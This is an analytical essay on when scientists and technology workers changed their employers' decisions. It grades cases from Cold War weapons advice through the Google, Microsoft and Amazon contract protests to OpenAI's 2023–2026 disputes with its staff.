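Officials' existing wishes predict the outcomes better than anything else in the table. DuBridge gave similar advice about two weapons, twenty years apart. In 1949 the armed forces wanted the first, and in 1969 the Secretary of Defense was willing to give up the second. But scientists can help to change what officials want. Truman wanted the May–Johnson bill in October 1945 and had dropped it by the end of the year. A fair test would need a record of what officials wanted before any scientist spoke to them. Such a record exists for Truman's position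 on that bill, but hardly at all for biological weapons.

Acting early helped less than one might expect. Scientists advised against the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one, but Truman overruled them in 1950, when refusing to build it would have badly hurt him politically. The campaign against biological weapons succeeded in 1969, when the programme was more than twenty-five years old, by which time few officials thought they needed the weapons.

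The number of signatures doesn't predict the outcome. Meselson's petition and the pledge against missile-defence money each drew several thousand names, with opposite results. Only eleven people signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, but researchers across the field stopped the experiments it covered, because the signers and their readers were the ones doing them. Nearly all the Thiokol engineers opposed the launch, and they knew more about the seals than anyone else on the call, but their managers held the power to refuse.

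*Containing science*, a dissertation on American scientists who opposed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, is more pessimistic and describes a "consistent defeat of scientists' dissent". According to the dissertation, the government questioned some critics' loyalty, promoted scientists who disagreed with them, and borrowed the critics' arguments when that was useful. Oppenheimer's hearing and Teller's rise fit this account well. Its conclusion is too strong for the missile-defence treaty of 1972, where scientists' arguments plainly helped. But the dissertation mainly covers requests to give up nuclear weapons that the government wanted. The only such request among the six cases, the advice of 1949, also failed.

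## What happened when technology workers opposed military and surveillance contracts?

Thiokol's managers could have kept Challenger on the ground by refusing to recommend the launch. Technology companies have a similar power over their customers because they can refuse to sell. From 2018 onwards, employees of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and later OpenAI pressed their employers to refuse sales to military, police and immigration agencies. But a police force or an army can often buy much the same software from another company, whereas NASA had no other supplier of boosters that night.

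As of early December 2026, the main disputes stood like this:

| Dispute | Grade | Displacement and durability |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Withdrawal | Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Google, Project Dragonfly, 2018–19 | Withdrawal that lasted without displacement | No sign of a revival, but China already had censored search engines |
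| Microsoft, immigration enforcement, 2018 | No change | The contract continued |
| Salesforce, border agency, 2018 | Changed wording or procedure | The contract continued |
| Chef, immigration enforcement, 2019 | Withdrawal | The agencies could keep running the open-source code |
| Microsoft, Army headset, 2019 | No change | Another company took over in 2025, for other reasons |
| Amazon, police use of Rekognition, 2018–21 | Delay or narrower use | Police bought face recognition elsewhere |
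| Google, Project Nimbus, 2021 onwards | No change | The contract continued |
| Microsoft, Israeli military unit, 2025 | Delay or narrower use | The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract, 2026 | Changed wording or procedure | Too recent to judge |
| Google, Pentagon contract, 2026 | No change | Too recent to judge |

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people for a human to check. Google joined as a subcontractor that September, and few of its employees knew. That month Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, warned colleagues in an email to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement, because she expected reporters to use it to damage the company.

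A news site revealed Google's role in Maven, a Pentagon contract, in March 2018 (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and the total later passed 4,000. The Software Ethics Casebook quotes the letter's opening claim, that Google "should not be in the business of war". The signers wanted Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. According to Digital Trends, they also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

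Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than a thousand AI researchers signed a letter supporting the protest. Gizmodo (2018), which had broken the story, called this the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. In mid-May, it judged that the pressure had had little effect, since Google was still defending the work.

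On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Pentagon contract. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, and that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI work.

The evidence that staff caused this withdrawal is stronger than in most cases. Google was still defending Maven in mid-May, so its managers had probably not already decided to leave. Customers were not boycotting Google over Maven, and Congress was not pressing it to stop. The outside pressure came mostly from journalists and from academics, many of whom Google wanted to hire. However, the embarrassing emails about how to announce the contract leaked in the last days of May, so it is hard to say how much the petition would have achieved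 without them. Withdrawing also cost Google little. According to leaked emails, the contract was worth about $15 million at first and might rise to $250 million, while Google's parent company took in more than $100 billion a year.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor, and Microsoft and Amazon also worked on the programme. In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Google's refusal may have slowed Maven for a while, but the programme grew much larger than it was when Google employees protested against it.

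### The AI Principles and their removal

A week after the Maven announcement, Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed applications Google would not pursue. Turner quotes the main ones: weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

This was less than the signers had asked for. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also allowed general-purpose software that a soldier might use for targeting, among many other things.

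The principles had some effect that autumn. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked the security certifications for parts of the contract, so it might not have won anyway. Microsoft won JEDI, but the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies to share its replacement.

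On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications, in an announcement co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Turner reports that Hassabis later insisted to staff that the principles had not changed, and that Google now asks whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh the harms". Turner objects that a principle has to rule something out in advance, or people will talk themselves out of following it when the time comes. Turner also argues that Google cannot weigh the harms of uses it is not allowed to see, as happens under a contract for classified work.

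The second objection is stronger, because no reviewer can apply a case-by-case test to a general-purpose model on a network the company can't access. The test can still stop a project whose purpose is obvious, and it seems to have done so once. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

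In March 2026 the New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract in 2018 after staff protests, and they feared it might do so again. Staff can therefore affect a sale by making their employer look like an unreliable supplier, though that also gives managers who want the sale a reason to keep dissent quiet.

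### Project Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google had been building a search app for China that would block websites and search terms banned by the government. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more information and for a say in ethical reviews. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned. In November several hundred employees signed a public letter calling on Google to cancel the project.

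Google had working prototypes of Dragonfly but had not launched it, and a launch would have needed Beijing's permission. Stopping the project would not break a contract or cut off any users, and Google would lose only the revenue it hoped to earn in China.

Dragonfly faced much stronger opposition outside Google than Maven had. Vice President Mike Pence called on the company to end the project, human-rights groups campaigned against it, and members of both parties questioned Pichai about it in Congress that December. America and China were also in a trade dispute. Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch search in China, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

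Staff affected Dragonfly in at least two ways, though outside pressure might have been enough to end it. Employees gave reporters the information that started the argument. The Intercept later reported that Google's privacy reviewers discovered the team had been using search queries from a Google-owned Chinese website without the usual review. Managers then told the engineers to stop using the data, and without it the engineers could not do much of their work. Unlike the people who signed the letters, the privacy reviewers had a recognised role in approving products.

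Dragonfly gets the top grade because Google dropped it and has not publicly revived it, and no one else built it instead. But no replacement was needed, since Chinese users already had Baidu and a censored version of Microsoft's Bing, so the grade is weak evidence of how freely anyone in China can search.

### Immigration contracts and the Army headset

In June 2018, while American officials were separating migrant children from their parents at the border, Microsoft employees asked their chief executive, Satya Nadella, to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Nadella answered that the contract covered email, calendars and documents and had nothing to do with separating families, and Microsoft kept it. More than 650 employees of Salesforce, a business-software company, objected to its work for Customs and Border Protection. Salesforce also kept its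 contract, but set up an office to oversee the ethical use of its technology.

A smaller company reversed its position within days. In September 2019 Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, learned that ICE was using the company's products. He withdrew code he had written and still controlled, and some of Chef's customers' systems stopped working. Chef's chief executive first defended the contract. Three days later he announced that Chef would let its contracts with ICE and the border agency expire. Employees had objected too, but Vargo could disrupt Chef's business immediately, and the ICE contract was worth only about $95,000.

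Staff have continued to raise concerns about immigration enforcement since then. In January 2026, after federal agents killed two people, Turner looked into Google's sales to the agencies involved and found that the company had already ignored a large petition about them. The next month, eight years after the first letters, employees wrote to the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon asking for "transparency about contracts" with the same agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

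In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers, and the Army said the aim was to increase "lethality". In February 2019 a group of employees asked the company to cancel it. Many of them had joined to build tools for architects, surgeons and game designers, and they complained that Microsoft had turned their work into a weapon without asking them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. Microsoft had already said that employees who objected to a project could apply to move to another, which helped individuals but didn't affect the project.

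In 2021 the Army expanded Microsoft's headset contract to as much as $21.9 billion over ten years. Then soldiers testing the headset reported headaches and nausea, and Congress cut most of the money for buying it. In 2025 Anduril, a weapons company, took over the programme. The headset's faults did far more to get Microsoft out of the contract than the employees' moral objection did.

### Amazon and Rekognition

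In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents showing that Amazon was selling Rekognition, its face-recognition software, to police forces. In June, employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, the chief executive, and asked him to stop the sales. According to one of them, 450 employees had signed by October, but Amazon kept selling the software to police.

Over the next two years, outside critics gathered evidence. The ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Researchers found that it made more errors on women with dark skin. Some shareholders proposed a ban on sales to governments, but others voted it down.

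On 10 June 2020, sixteen days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition software. IBM had left the facial recognition business two days earlier, and Microsoft followed Amazon a day later. The Amazon employees' letter opposing sales to police was two years old by then, so it was probably at most a small part of the cause. Amazon had continued those sales despite the letter and technical criticism of the software, and paused them during the largest protests against the police in decades.

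Amazon extended its pause on police use of Rekognition indefinitely in 2021. The pause covers only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024, a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Companies such as Clearview AI also kept selling face recognition to the police, so most forces had, at most, to change supplier.

### Google, Microsoft and Israel

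Google's employees had much less leverage over Nimbus than over Maven. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the Nimbus contract guarantees continuous service and bars Google and Amazon from denying it to particular parts of the Israeli government. So even a sympathetic manager could not compromise by cutting off a single military unit, as Microsoft later did. Google says that its Israeli work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. Biddle reports that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its main weapons manufacturers.

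On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the cloud division's chief executive. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about fifty in all by the organisers' count. The organisers said some of those fired had only been bystanders, while Google said it had confirmed each person's part in disrupting the workplace. Many of the dismissed workers filed a complaint with the federal labour board, arguing that the firings were retaliation.

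Google had not dismissed people for signing the Maven letter in 2018, but occupying an executive's office is more disruptive than signing a petition. The dismissals also made protest riskier for everyone who stayed, and Google and Amazon kept the contract.

Microsoft went further than Google, though only after more than a year of protest. The order of events helps to separate the causes:

- In May 2024 current and former employees launched a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, after Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They demanded that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military.
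- In May 2025 Microsoft said that its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.
- On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure servers in Europe.
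- On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review, with an outside law firm. Protesters camped at its headquarters later that month and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several employees who had taken part.
- On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Microsoft's withdrawal came seven weeks after the press investigation, which looks like the immediate cause. Fifteen months of staff protest had led only to reviews. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that it had drawn on sources Microsoft could not use, because the company does not read its customers' data.

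Microsoft's terms of service already forbade using its products for mass surveillance of civilians, so Smith could present the withdrawal as enforcing a rule that applied to every customer, without taking a position on the war. This made the concession easier to make, but it also limited the withdrawal to services used in breach of that rule. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued.

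The staff deserve credit along with the press, because the Guardian's investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people inside the company. The employees who disclosed what they knew probably had more effect than those who occupied an office, though the protests may have made it harder for Microsoft to wait for the story to fade.

The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon, one of the two Nimbus suppliers.

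### The Pentagon's AI contracts in 2026

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements behind the 2026 protests. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the American military. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

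Nolan explains that lawful use is broad enough to let American agencies buy people's personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles. Anthropic would not extend its contract to classified networks without bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon gave it a deadline of Friday the 27th.

Staff at other companies then organised quickly. The letter with the most support, "We Will Not Be Divided", came from employees of Google and OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked both companies' leaders to "stand together" and refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic mass surveillance and on killing without human oversight. The Decoder initially counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI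 employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. Turner separately collected about 250 signatures at Google on a petition to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist.

When one company refuses a contract, the work only moves to its rivals, as Palantir's growth after Maven showed. The signers of the joint letter sensibly tried to get the rivals to refuse together, but this required every capable supplier to refuse, and the letter covered only two. OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and xAI accepted similar terms.

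The terms that OpenAI and Google accepted differ in ways that matter:

| Subject | OpenAI, as first published | OpenAI, after 2 March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
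| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged | "Should not be used for" weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies | Not mentioned | Excluded unless both sides sign a new agreement | No exclusion reported |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Unchanged | Google adjusts them when the government asks |

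OpenAI's amendment closed a gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first version covered only "private information", which would have left out location, browsing and financial records that the government can buy. But the new promise applies to "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it is unclear what happens when an analyst collects Americans' data while looking for something else. The weapons clause did not change, and it forbids only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) maintains that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so that later governments cannot loosen them. The published extract supports this for one Pentagon directive, which it cites by date, but is less clear on whether the "law, regulation, or Department policy" on human control is also fixed.

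Staff were one of several groups pressing OpenAI that weekend. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT, and lawyers were publicly criticizing the contract in detail. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, left because of the controversy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in an internal post that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and asked the Pentagon to reopen it.

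The Pentagon had its own reason to agree and lost very little by doing so, because a concession to OpenAI made Anthropic look unreasonable. One official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The result counts as "changed wording or procedure". If the Pentagon really does keep the model away from its intelligence agencies, "narrower use" would be fairer, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

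Google's staff organised at least as much as OpenAI's but got less. Turner recalls senior managers telling him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo arguing that it would, but did not persuade them. After Google signed the deal on 27 April, the open letter against it grew to about a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Nolan that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain.

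Pressure from outsiders probably explains the difference between the two companies. OpenAI's deal was the first after the break with Anthropic and drew weeks of criticism, and people could protest by cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions. By late April the public had largely moved on. Google could also point to other suppliers, and Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company saying it was proud to join "a broad consortium" of AI companies. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies had agreed to any lawful use on its classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Google's staff may have delayed the signing, since their support for Anthropic in court worried some officials. But no evidence shows that they changed the deal's terms, so the grade is "no change".

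These grades depend on contracts that the public has mostly not seen. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon has not yet produced the version it says is correct. If OpenAI is right, the company removed an important term before any protest began, and the public learned of it only by accident.

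Anthropic's leaders made the decision to refuse, and they had the authority to do so. In August 2026 a federal judge overturned the Pentagon's designation of the company as a "supply chain risk", but by then the Pentagon had other suppliers. Nor had it stopped using Anthropic's model immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had used the model in bombing Iran, including to identify targets, despite the ban.

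Some DeepMind employees have since turned from petitions to labour law. On 12 November 2026 two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, says about 1,000 staff could be covered and the company would have to respect the result. DeepMind says it has listened to both sides and acted in good faith. A win would give the unions a legal right to bargain, which no petition has given Google's staff. But under British law that right covers pay, hours and holidays, so the company could still refuse to discuss military contracts.

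## When have employees forced the leaders of AI labs to back down?

OpenAI staff have won several disputes with their leaders without any formal right to bargain. Between 2023 and 2026, those leaders gave way on who should run the company, what departing employees could say, who would control the business, and where the president's political money went. None of these disputes was about a deployment decision, such as releasing a model, so the outcome scale here applies to whatever decision the staff opposed.

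### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a capped return, but the non-profit's board kept control so that the mission would come before profit. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, presents the board's control as a way to restrain OpenAI's leaders. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not vote the directors out.

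On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned in protest. Investors pressed for Altman's return all weekend, but on Sunday night the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team.

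On Monday, staff began circulating a letter that called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back.

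People who threaten to resign usually risk losing their pay and having to leave alone. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and its technology chief publicly offered to match their pay. Since 97% of the staff signed the letter, nobody would have left alone. AI specialists were also in high demand elsewhere (Fortune, 2023). The staff therefore looked very likely to carry out their threat, which means a high *p* in the bargaining rule *p × C > K*. The true likelihood may have been lower, since Business Insider later quoted an employee as saying that no one wanted to go to Microsoft, but the directors couldn't have known that at the time.

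The cost, *C*, was close to the whole company. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to the Associated Press (2023). This was not obviously a reason for the board to yield, since by the signers' account the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. However, the staff were threatening to carry on the same work at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could stop them. The prospect of displacement for once made the staff's threat stronger, because directors who worried about safety would have lost their control over the technology without slowing it down much.

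The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, three times its previous valuation according to CNBC (2023). Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, report that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. According to The Information, the sale was back on track once Altman returned, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more. *OpenAI governance by force*, from the investment research firm Sacra, puts the pay of technical staff at a minimum of $925,000 a year, only about a third of it in cash, so most of their pay depended on the valuation that the board had put at risk by firing Altman.

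It's hard to say how much this counted. The board had also refused to explain itself properly, which would have angered even staff who owned no shares. Some signers had serious doubts about Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained about him to the board, yet 中国企业家杂志 says she was the first to sign. She later testified that she backed his return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written a 52-page document on Altman's conduct and helped to organise the dismissal. He also feared a collapse and voted to reinstate Altman, Republic World reports. So the 747 signatures show that people wanted OpenAI to survive, but are weaker evidence that they trusted Altman.

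Investors had even more money at stake. By Sacra's figures, those who had bought in at a $1 billion valuation had paper returns of 86 times their money. The dates suggest that their pressure wasn't enough by itself, because they pushed all weekend and the board still appointed Shear, then gave way within two days of the staff letter. But the letter depended on Microsoft's job offer, which had arrived only hours earlier, so staff and investors won this together. Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that he and his colleagues had discussed fourteen possible new directors and vetoed at least two.

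Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, left the board. Toner had complained, among other things, that Altman did not tell the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT (Lazzaro, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the loss of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal" in the company's change of culture. The new directors kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they knew that most of the directors who last used it had left the board.

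OpenAI's staff got the board's decision to fire Altman reversed, and he was still in charge three years later, so this case earns the top grade. It also fits poorly with Burja and Lerangis's thesis about decision-makers, because the board had undisputed authority and its decision lasted four days. Stimson's veto on bombing Kyoto held in 1945, but Groves couldn't have taken the bomb to a rival employer. How much power a decision right gives seems to depend on how much its holder can bear to lose by using it.

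### The exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he believed this would cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

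For about a month nothing visibly changed. Then, in May:

- In the middle of the month Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on how to control future superhuman AI, announced that they were leaving. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).
- On the 17th Vox published the terms of the exit agreement.
- On the 18th Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.
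- On the 22nd Vox published company documents that contained such clauses, some of them bearing Altman's signature.
- By the 24th OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

The release seems to have reached most people. In an online discussion among people close to the dispute, one participant said that, apart from people with mutual agreements, they knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not been released. Another pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

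The press report probably triggered Altman's first concession, which came the next day. The refusal mattered because it left someone who knew the terms free to talk about them. Nobody needed to organise a walkout. If OpenAI had never used the clause, it lost little by giving it up (*K* was small), while keeping it would have put off recruits and invited lawsuits. Every employee would leave eventually, so they could all share this complaint whatever they thought about AI safety. Lazzaro suggested that month that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to attract researchers.

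OpenAI is not known to have brought the clause back, so this case also gets the top grade, although there was no project for a competitor to take over. The more important effect was on later disputes, because former employees could now criticise the company without risking their savings.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit parent would receive shares and give up control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then ran a rival lab, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

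In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked the judge for permission to file a brief supporting Musk's side. *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, describes their motion. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had used the non-profit's control to recruit them and reassure them about safety, which outsiders could not have testified to. Later that month a group of former employees, academics and others published a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

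On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. The conversion still went ahead that October, and ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Former employees had almost no leverage of their own because they had no labour to withhold. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had plenty, since OpenAI was a Delaware charity with its assets in California and they could go to court to protect those assets. Even a long delay would have hurt OpenAI, because SoftBank, the lead investor in a planned $40 billion funding round, could halve the round if OpenAI had not finished converting by the end of 2025. OpenAI attributed its May decision to talks with the two offices and to "hearing from civic leaders".

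Both attorneys general were also looking into the plan by December 2024, before the former employees spoke up. In October 2025 they set conditions for not opposing the conversion, including that a safety committee of the Foundation could order precautions, up to halting the release of a model. So it seems fair to give the attorneys general most of the credit and to treat the former employees as useful witnesses, though how much they helped is unclear because the negotiations were private.

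There is some doubt about how much OpenAI gave up. At the trial of Musk's case in May 2026, his lawyer argued that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, had hired its first employees a month before the trial and mainly made grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's lawyer had an interest in making this argument, but nearly the same people did sit on both boards when the conversion closed. The nearest grade is "delay or narrower use", because OpenAI dropped a central part of its plan. If the Foundation never overrules the company, "changed wording or procedure" will prove more accurate.

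### Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new $100 million network of super PACs, to support politicians friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brockman and his wife Anna promised $50 million and paid half of it that year.

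In February 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company would not fund super PACs, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. But Lehane had advised on setting up one of them, Leading the Future. The director of Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, told a reporter that OpenAI was one of his four funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money.

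At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship. On 1 June the company published a statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), saying that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of it. Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public did not learn of this until the New York Times reported it on 30 September.

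Brockman may have had doubts before the staff meeting. The super PAC had said that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, so it was already late by the end of March (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In a May interview, Brockman also said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. But the Slack message is the only explanation he is known to have given, and it is about the effect on the company and its staff. Employees probably helped turn the late payment into a cancelled one, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

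Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on the backlash outside the company. By the autumn, association with Leading the Future had become a serious liability for candidates, and about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers had urged their party in a letter to refuse its money. The letter came out well after Brockman's June message, so it can't have prompted that message. But reporters had already embarrassed the group in May by revealing that Build American AI was paying influencers to warn about Chinese AI.

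Nobody is known to have threatened a walkout over the super PAC, but managers had reason to worry about losing people. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. It also quotes an OpenAI investor as saying that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top talent. Anthropic was an obvious place to go. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff were supporting the same side as Anthropic's employees and executives. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist who obtained the Slack messages, interprets OpenAI's public distancing as a message to its own staff. On that reading, the distancing would succeed if employees stopped feeling responsible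 for the super PAC, even if nobody in Washington believed it. This is a plausible inference, since Transformer found that the June statement pleased several employees.

Other employees opposed Brockman with their own money. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He said four years of safety research could be wasted without rules to hold companies accountable. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future had.

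Brockman's second payment would have added a third to the $75.8 million that Leading the Future had raised by then. The group continued without it and still had $31 million for the midterm elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The grade is "withdrawal", but it applies only to one donor's money, and the phrase "at this time" leaves him free to change his mind.

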